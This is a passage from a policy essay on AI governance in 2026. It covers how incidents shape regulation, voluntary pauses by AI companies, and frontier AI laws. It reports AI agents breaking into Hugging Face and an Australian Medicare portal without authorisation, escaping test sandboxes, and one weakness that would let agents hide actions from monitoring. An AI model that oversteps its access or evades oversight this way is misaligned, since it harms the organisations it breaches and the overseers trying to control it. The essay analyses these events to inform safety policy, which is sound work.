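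Fast progress probably hurts the chance of a detailed treaty more than it helps. It could still make a simple halt, which needs less negotiation, more likely if it produced alarming evidence before economies came to depend on the most capable systems. AI might turn out better than the bomb in this respect, because a new model can reveal a new danger within weeks, while a large company may take years to reorganise its work around that model.

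### How dependent economies have become

Investment has grown fastest. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026 on data centres and other long-lived assets, 77% more than in 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue also rose, to more than $40 billion in August (The Business Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, 2026), about twice its level at the end of 2025.

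Use of AI by other businesses lags behind. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites census figures showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Most American firms could still manage without AI, and many that use it have yet to earn much from it. For now, those who depend on AI are mainly the companies and investors who have paid for the data centres.

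Reliance on AI doesn't necessarily mean reliance on more powerful AI. A bank that answers customers with today's models could keep using them if companies stopped training new ones, and data centres could keep earning money by running them. When the Commerce Department's order made Anthropic switch off its two newest models in June 2026, customers could turn to older models or to competitors. This is only modest evidence, because the suspension was short and few customers could have built their work around such new models.

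Finance connects the two kinds of reliance more closely. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes a valuation many times the company's yearly revenue. Investors who pay that much are betting on enormous growth, which a halt to new models would put in doubt. Trump has ruled out any regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", so falling share prices could block a halt even if most businesses would barely notice the lack of new models.

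Defence against hacking could create a stronger lock-in. Once criminals or a hostile state have a model that can break into well-protected systems, banks and armies will want one at least as good to find their own weaknesses first. Each new model becomes a reason to build the next, and a government that stopped would worry about being attacked, as a nuclear power would if it disarmed. Governments could reduce this pressure by repairing old software and restricting access to the best hacking tools, but only if they did so before every rival had comparable models.

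Collingridge's remedy was to keep decisions reversible by moving in small steps and choosing technologies that people can change when they discover a mistake. For AI, this could mean requiring hospitals, banks and armed forces to be able to fall back on older models. That would make a halt easier, but it would not protect against a first mistake that nobody survives. To guard against that, governments would have to decide in advance what evidence should trigger a halt. The commentary from China's state broadcaster proposed that the two countries define a serious loss of control, but as an event to report rather than a reason to halt. If early rules tend to become binding without changing much, it is more important for the first version to specify when developers must stop than to be legally binding from the start.

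## Whether visible incidents change what governments do

Governments often act on a danger only after it has hurt somebody. Political scientists call the accident or attack that prompts them to act a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), defined it as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible, and that policy makers and the public learn about at almost the same time. Officials therefore cannot settle on an explanation before the public hears the news.

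The attention an incident attracts doesn't last. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), described a "policy window", a short period in which a new law becomes possible because people see a problem, somebody has a solution ready and the political mood favours action. While the window is open, groups compete to explain the event, since each explanation implies a different remedy. After a train crash, a union may blame long shifts while the company blames one driver. People can likewise use an AI incident to support either of Sears's accounts, that people can't control the technology or that the nation needs better technology than its enemies have.

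### What makes new rules last

An event seems most likely to produce lasting rules when people agree on its cause, a draft law is ready, an organised group keeps pressing for it, and those who must obey it can afford to. These conditions all held after the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, and under pressure from environmental groups it passed a law in August 1990. The law required double hulls on new tankers, which shipping companies could afford.

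The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 met these conditions for two agreements. Messages between Moscow and Washington had taken hours to arrive, so both sides could see the need for a hotline, which did not limit either side's weapons. A ban on nuclear tests was harder because negotiators, who had been meeting since 1958, were stuck on how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow on its territory. In July 1963 they left out underground tests, the only ones that seemed to need inspectors, and agreed in less than two weeks to ban all the others. Campaigners had warned about radioactive fallout for years, so the treaty already had supporters. It is still in force, but the two countries moved their tests underground and carried out more of them than before.

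The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 met fewer of the conditions. Governments adopted the conventions on warning and assistance within five months because they could build on voluntary guidelines the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued in 1984 and 1985. But they disagreed about the cause. Western officials blamed Soviet reactor design and secrecy, which gave them little reason to accept new limits on their own plants. Soviet officials at first mostly blamed the operators. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, while France kept building new ones. The last reactor at Chernobyl ran until December 2000.

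### Runaway agents and AI-assisted attacks

Some of the AI incidents of 2026 involved runaway agents, AI systems that entered other people's computers without any human telling them to. In others, criminals or hostile states used AI as a tool. Only the incidents involving runaway agents are direct evidence for the warning about losing control of AI.

The best-known runaway agents attacked Hugging Face in July. METR investigated and found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part. Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with a Chinese model because more tightly restricted American ones proved less useful, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese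 company Moonshot, got round the restrictions in a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone.

The Australian case is the best documented because a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from them. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

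Stone (2026) reports in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that the company discovered the breach 54 days later and took another 30 days to report it. It emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws, and officials opened the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. White reports in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in New York, announced an investigation on the day that AI executives addressed the Security Council. Birkland's definition assumes that officials and the public learn of an event together, but here the government learned of the breach a month after the company did and almost two weeks before the public.

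AI-assisted attacks multiplied in the autumn. October's incidents included the theft of data from Denmark's population register and a series of attacks that led Japan to declare a "cyber-security state of emergency", according to Wilson's *What happened in Black October?* (2026). Hackers also used AI agents against 16 Korean banks and investment companies, according to Hindustan Times' *The internet is under attack, and we have very few answers*. AM800 CKLW's *More than 125,000 files compromised in Global Affairs cyberattack* (2026) reports that an attack on a Canadian export permit system compromised roughly 125,000 documents and affected about 4,600 people and organisations. On 27 November Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) announced disruption that it later attributed to a cyberattack. It had found no evidence of lost customer data, and it kept paying pensions and benefits,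 according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026).

It is often hard to tell how much AI contributed to an incident. The month's largest loss was the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Protos' *Crypto survived cybersecurity awareness month… just* describes a campaign that began with hackers deceiving employees. The FBI blamed a group linked to North Korea, which denies involvement. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that recent AI-assisted attackers had exploited old weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and at less cost. Some failures were not attacks. The top homeland security official blamed ageing computers for outages that halted American air travel and disrupted a bank's services in November, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026).

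### What the incidents caused

Officials often cite a recent incident to justify something they had already planned. To say that an incident caused a response, one needs some reason to think that officials would not have acted as soon without it.

US senators responded to the Hugging Face attack with an inquiry and a hearing. Josh Hawley, a Republican, cited "new, disturbing evidence" when he opened an inquiry into OpenAI on 9 September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Members of both parties sent the company questions, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). On 30 September Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue AI", which Altman declined to attend, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). The day before the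 hearing, a legal group had sued OpenAI in California to stop its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

The White House preferred cooperation to new law. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September, and the vice-president praised the administration for working with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). By mid-October Trump's new Super Intelligence Force was telling AI companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to announce by then how they would keep models from entering systems "in unexpected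 ways" (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The clause on unexpected access closely matches what the runaway agents did that summer.

The Medicare breach in Australia led to a taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies. OpenAI told an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

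In London, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four principles on 30 November, three days after the DWP announced its disruption: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and AI for good. Burnham says in the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) that they came out of talks with AI companies, the AI Security Institute and other leaders. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) reports that his AI minister was already asking for more action on unauthorised agents in October. The attack on the DWP therefore probably affected his timing and choice of example more than his policy, although it directly prompted a review of cyber defences across government.

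| Official response | Already under way? | What an incident probably added |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate inquiry and "rogue AI" hearing | No | The Hugging Face attack prompted both |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation of AI companies | Yes, since before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Axios | Perhaps some urgency |
| White House accord and task force | Partly, since the June order had already set up tests of new models | Promised controls on runaway agents |
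| Australian taskforce and rapid review | No | The Medicare breach prompted both |
| Australian AI safety law, planned for 2027 | Partly | More political support |
| British principles for the G20 | Yes | Timing and an example |
| China's third AI safety framework, September 2026 | Yes, after versions in 2024 and 2025 | Unclear |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | Partly, since the leaders had agreed in May to restart talks | A subject that both sides could discuss |

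Incidents quickly led to inquiries and reviews, which demanded little of governments. The proposed laws and international rules go back further, and they will take longer to adopt than a policy window usually stays open. Burnham wants leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. In Washington, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming Democratic committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority. More incidents could keep the window open, but the Senate can also act without them. A hearing planned for January follows an audit in which government investigators got four popular chatbots to plan terrorist attacks, according to CBS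 News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). The audit began in December 2025, months before the Hugging Face attack.

### How officials explained the incidents

Australian officials first handled the Medicare breach as an ordinary security failure. In their briefing for the minister, they called it "low impact" and saw no implications for regulation. The agency's security chief wrote that his team had wanted to get it "nailed down from a cyber incident perspective". A ministerial aide suggested informing the country's AI Safety Institute, partly because "we will get asked when they were advised".

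Hawley also drew on ordinary law with his rule for AI companies, "if you break it, you pay for it". A security expert quoted in Lake (2026), *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, wants criminal charges against companies whose AI hacks others, and thinks talk of autonomous AI is absurd. The expert has a point, because a company that blames its agent may escape blame itself. But a company can be fully responsible for a system and still be unable to control it. A company also can't pay out more than it is worth, so liability can deter a breach like the one at Medicare much better than it can deter a catastrophe.

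Burnham came closest to the humanity account. He told MPs that "humans have to remain in control of this technology" and read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute said, with great uncertainty, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. His example, the attack on the DWP, supports that concern less well. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* presents the attack as a reason for the government's work on AI safety, but the government has not publicly identified the attackers. If a criminal gang did it with AI tools, the attack is evidence of criminal misuse rather than of AI escaping human control. Canada's response fits the national account better. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, described the attacks on his government as a "threat to our national security", and his foreign minister planned to raise the subject with NATO.

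In Washington many politicians took the incidents as a reason to stay ahead of China. According to a Portuguese-language report, *China* (2026), Trump criticised executives who wanted a slowdown on 14 September, said it would benefit China, and told them not to kill the goose that lays the golden eggs. At Hawley's hearing, senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead. Two other senators, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, wrote to the White House in November about recent incidents, including one in which a Chinese model tried to connect to a server in China during a test. They asked for security standards for AI agents, but also for faster development of AI tools for defence.

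Chinese officials accepted that AI was dangerous but distrusted the Americans who warned about it. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's infrastructure. The next day the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to calls for a slowdown by criticising people who spread threat narratives and provoke confrontation, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that on 15 September he said governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". Chinese officials had recognised this risk before the incidents, since their 2024 framework described AI that copies itself and competes with humans for control.

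Even people who sincerely believe AI is dangerous can see the danger as a reason to race. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks".

### Whether it would take a disaster

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, expect an "AI Chernobyl" to push Trump and Xi to negotiate. In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Jeremie Harris imagined a rogue AI incident that cut off power to 93 million people for a month and killed two million. He expects Trump would then meet Xi and demand that China stop. He rules out a formal treaty because the Senate would have to ratify it, and he says nobody yet has the technology to verify with confidence that China had complied.

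One could go further than their forecast and claim that only mass deaths could bring about a halt. No incident since July has moved either government to limit how capable its systems become, which gives that claim some support. But a near miss that frightened both leaders might also be enough. The Cuban missile crisis led to two agreements without a war, and the reason seems to be that Kennedy and Khrushchev had spent thirteen days believing they might have to fight one. Governments also agreed to protect the ozone layer without waiting for mass deaths. The closest AI has come to such a near miss was perhaps the false intelligence report that nearly led to a clash in the spring of 2026, but the danger then was accidental war, which is more a reason to set up a hotline than to halt AI development.

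Mass deaths might not bring the two countries together either. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. American and Chinese officials blamed each other for it, and the United States did not join the agreement on future pandemics that other governments adopted in 2025. A blackout caused by AI could divide the two countries more, because it would look like an attack. OpenAI took 54 days to find out what its own agent had done in Australia, and a president whose cities had no power would not wait that long before deciding whom to blame. If he blamed China, the disaster would strengthen the national account.

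Smaller incidents could prepare governments to respond better or make them complacent. Every runaway agent so far has left the public mostly unharmed, and officials who handle a dozen such cases may come to see them as routine. Aviation offers a better model. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. American regulators then set up a confidential system for reporting near misses. Requiring companies to report AI incidents could help in a similar way, but only if they report within days instead of months and someone has the power to take the system out of use.

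The plan to wait for a disaster also assumes that people would be able to recover from the first one. Let *r* be the yearly chance of an AI disaster that governments could recover from, *u* the chance of one that they could not, and *h* the chance that a recoverable disaster leads to an effective halt. The chance that the first disaster leads to such a halt is then roughly

*h* × *r* ÷ (*r* + *u*).

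If recoverable disasters are four times as likely as unrecoverable ones, and half of them lead to a halt, there is a 40% chance that the first disaster leads to a halt. Some governments that failed to act on the first warning might get another. But as AI systems become more capable, unrecoverable disasters probably become more likely relative to recoverable ones, because the systems are harder to stop once they have escaped.

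The Harrises' advice to develop verification and enforcement tools now is sounder than the forecast, because following it would raise *h* whatever kind of event came first. The hotline is a poor model for those tools. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, points out that a few states hold nuclear weapons in known places under a chain of command, whereas most AI risk has no such limits. After Chernobyl, governments started with the rules they had already drafted. The AI measures closest to ready at the end of 2026 are incident reports, audits and cyber defences, so governments would most likely adopt those after a disaster in the near future.

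## Restraint by companies and ordinary law without a great-power agreement

Companies and legislatures can act on the danger from AI without waiting for a disaster or for an agreement between the United States and China. If doing so made people much safer, it would disprove premise 1 of the argument built on Sears's work, that lasting protection needs agreement among the great powers. Several companies slowed parts of their work in 2026, and the European Union and some American states now have laws on the most capable models.

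### Why restraint can start below the state

In 1946 only governments could decide whether to build atomic bombs, but today the head of OpenAI or Anthropic can order staff to stop a training run. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, and they depend on even fewer suppliers for chips, which are far harder to obtain than uranium turned out to be. Nvidia designs most of these companies' chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

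These suppliers have no commercial reason to limit sales, so the supply chain is mainly a tool for governments. The US government uses it to hold China back, which fits the national account of the danger. Voluntary restraint has to come from the companies that train the models.

### What companies have stopped, and for how long

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped that pledge in a rewritten policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Yet Anthropic has slowed some of its work twice since then, and OpenAI has done so three times.

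| When | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant for its next products | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days |
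| September 2026 | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that OpenAI moved resources to safety work that month. Reuters reported that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

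During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. In an earlier pilot review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every such flaw in its production safeguards, but the evaluators said they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

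Anthropic's delay is longer and did not follow a particular incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company is continuing smaller research projects and announced two improved models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

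These pauses gave engineers time to find real weaknesses, but they were short given how fast models were improving. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months, six weeks is roughly a third of a doubling. In early November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). At that rate, Anthropic could halve its speed and still improve its models as fast as it did in late 2025.

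### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei set out a plan for slowing the whole industry. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying the 2023 models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers could now make good use of extra time.

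His first step is for companies to give outside evaluators lasting access like employees have. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third is for democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the first step. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but named no policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. He later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported the proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered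 the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown.

Anthropic began the first step on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without approval, but Anthropic may remove certain confidential details. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

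The arrangement had its first serious test three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the material could have helped other AI developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. But outsiders can't examine the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

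This is still better than self-reporting. Amodei had acknowledged that in Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The blogger Zvi thinks both companies have fallen short of full employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

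The second step has produced proposals but no agreement. On 30 November OpenAI suggested that developers agree on capability thresholds and cross each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough, starting with their ability to monitor a model's behaviour. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that it wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

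perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*]

Here *N* is the number of pieces of text, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score. Perplexity is precise and usually improves steadily during the first stage of training. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its perplexity, so a perplexity threshold could miss the abilities that caused trouble in the summer. OpenAI wants developers to use other tests as well.

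Amodei announced the training delay the same day in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new, more capable model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help.

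### What limits voluntary restraint

A slowdown by some AI companies can delay the next dangerous capability by no more than their lead over the companies that don't join. Suppose a group is 12 months ahead and the others keep working at their usual speed. If the group stops work, the capability arrives later by the length of the pause, up to 12 months, because by then an outsider has caught up. Working at half speed doesn't raise this limit. The group would take 24 months to lose its lead, but the total delay would still be 12 months.

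According to Amodei, the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months. Anthropic alone could therefore delay a dangerous capability by a few months at most, and not at all if OpenAI is equally advanced. If all the American companies held back together, they might delay it by up to a year. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" to improve alignment, so by his figures American restraint would provide one year at best.

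The lead can change. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to restrict chip sales to China and better protect American models from theft, both of which would lengthen the lead. Chinese developers might also slow down if they had fewer American advances to copy. But measures that hold China back make Amodei's third step harder. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that Alberto quotes, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep American dominance.

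Open models also limit what a company can achieve by restraint. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, nobody can recall every copy. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that got round restrictions in a British test, is open. A company that holds back a dangerous ability can delay its spread only until somebody publishes a model that has it.

Investors have so far been less of an obstacle than one might expect. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, and 11 days later it announced the training delay. Ortutay reports that its shares rose 15.9% that day. One day of trading is weak evidence, and shareholders may react differently to a delay that loses the company customers. OpenAI has already cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. But in *People must remain in control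 of the future*, it also credits competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

Common standards could conflict with American antitrust law, which forbids many agreements among competitors to limit what they produce. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. Courts might be more sympathetic to companies that delayed something dangerous, but lawyers can't count on that. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A president could provide that support under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they join a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors for national security. Trump has shown no interest in using the act to slow AI down.

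### The White House accord

The administration has supported outside checks instead. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, they promised internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the auditor promise as a partnership with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord therefore extended part of Amodei's first step to companies that had not adopted it, including Musk's xAI.

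No Chinese company signed the accord, and nobody can enforce it in court, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories' December promise to have auditors in place by the end of the year gives the public a date by which to judge them. An auditor could catch a company that ignores its own safety rules, but the accord sets no limit on how capable a model may become and no rule for when a company must stop.

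### What the law now requires

Several laws go further, because companies can't withdraw from them when competition gets harder. The table shows the duties that most directly concern catastrophic risk.

| Law | Main duties | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable general-purpose models, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | Duties since August 2025; enforcement by the European Commission since August 2026 |
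| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act lists loss of control among the risks companies should assess, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The European Commission can demand information, test a model itself and, if the risk is serious, order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its yearly worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $40 billion could be fined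 up to $1.2 billion.

California's law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include a model evading its developer's control. The law also covers models used only internally, which matters because the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for these companies. Zvi adds that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with the law and kept a separate policy for its real decisions, so a company can satisfy the law without changing much.

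New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law, which has no such ban. Companies have had to register since November 2026, although most duties start in January, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois also has a law on frontier AI.

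None of these laws lets an official stop a company from training a more capable model in the United States. The EU's strongest power is over sales in Europe, and its Act exempts military and national security uses. The president also opposes the American laws, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Amodei's November proposal for a federal law would fill part of this gap. It would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and would let regulators block a model's training or release if they judged the risk unacceptable. In passages that Zvi quotes, Amodei says states should remain free to go further in most areas, and compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* suggests such a law has better prospects in the new Democratic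 Congress, but Trump could veto it.

Delay is also a problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. New York's legislature passed the first version of its AI law in June 2025. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it will have grown more than twentyfold between that vote and the date the law takes full effect.

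### Risk management or emergency powers

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would still choose ordinary law over emergency politics. They distinguish defending against a threat, which can justify secrecy and exceptional powers, from managing a risk, which requires precautions that officials maintain for years. Risk management doesn't need an enemy, so rivals can cooperate on it more easily. It also gives governments less of an excuse to expand their own power. Drug and aircraft makers already have to report tests and failures to regulators, even though nobody has declared an emergency.

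They also argue that a state can protect humanity while acting only in its own interest. If the United States makes its companies guard their models against Chinese spies, the models will also be harder for terrorists to steal. Safeguards against models helping to make biological weapons protect people in every country, whatever the government's motive. This is the best objection to premise 1, because neither measure requires the great powers to agree. The objection is weaker for loss of control, because the protection lasts only until a developer elsewhere builds a system as dangerous as the ones restrained at home.

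Recent American policy gives their claim about durability mixed support. The emergency order that shut off Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks, while California's law has been in force all year. But Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, their main example of the risk approach, on his first day back in office. A precaution seems more likely to last if a legislature has passed it, whether or not anyone describes the danger as a risk.

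Critics of risk management can point out that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves concede that a system in which governments register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. A lasting halt would need something similar. If those who warn of extinction are right, ordinary law might therefore provide many useful precautions but not the one needed for survival.

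Amodei doesn't think a halt is necessary. He believes that companies can build AI safely, that its benefits are too great to give up and that authoritarian states must not get it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible. Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he is so confident or how he would find out in time that he was wrong. If regulators had the power to block training, the decision whether to stop would depend less on one executive's judgement.

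Ordinary law can stop a dangerous product when a regulator already has that power. After two crashes killed 346 people, aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, and American airlines could not fly passengers on it again for more than 20 months. China grounded it two days before the United States did, though the two countries were in a trade war and no treaty required it. But neither country stood to gain from flying an unsafe aircraft, whereas a government that believes "whoever wins SI wins" would expect to gain a great deal from continuing to train a model after its rival had stopped.
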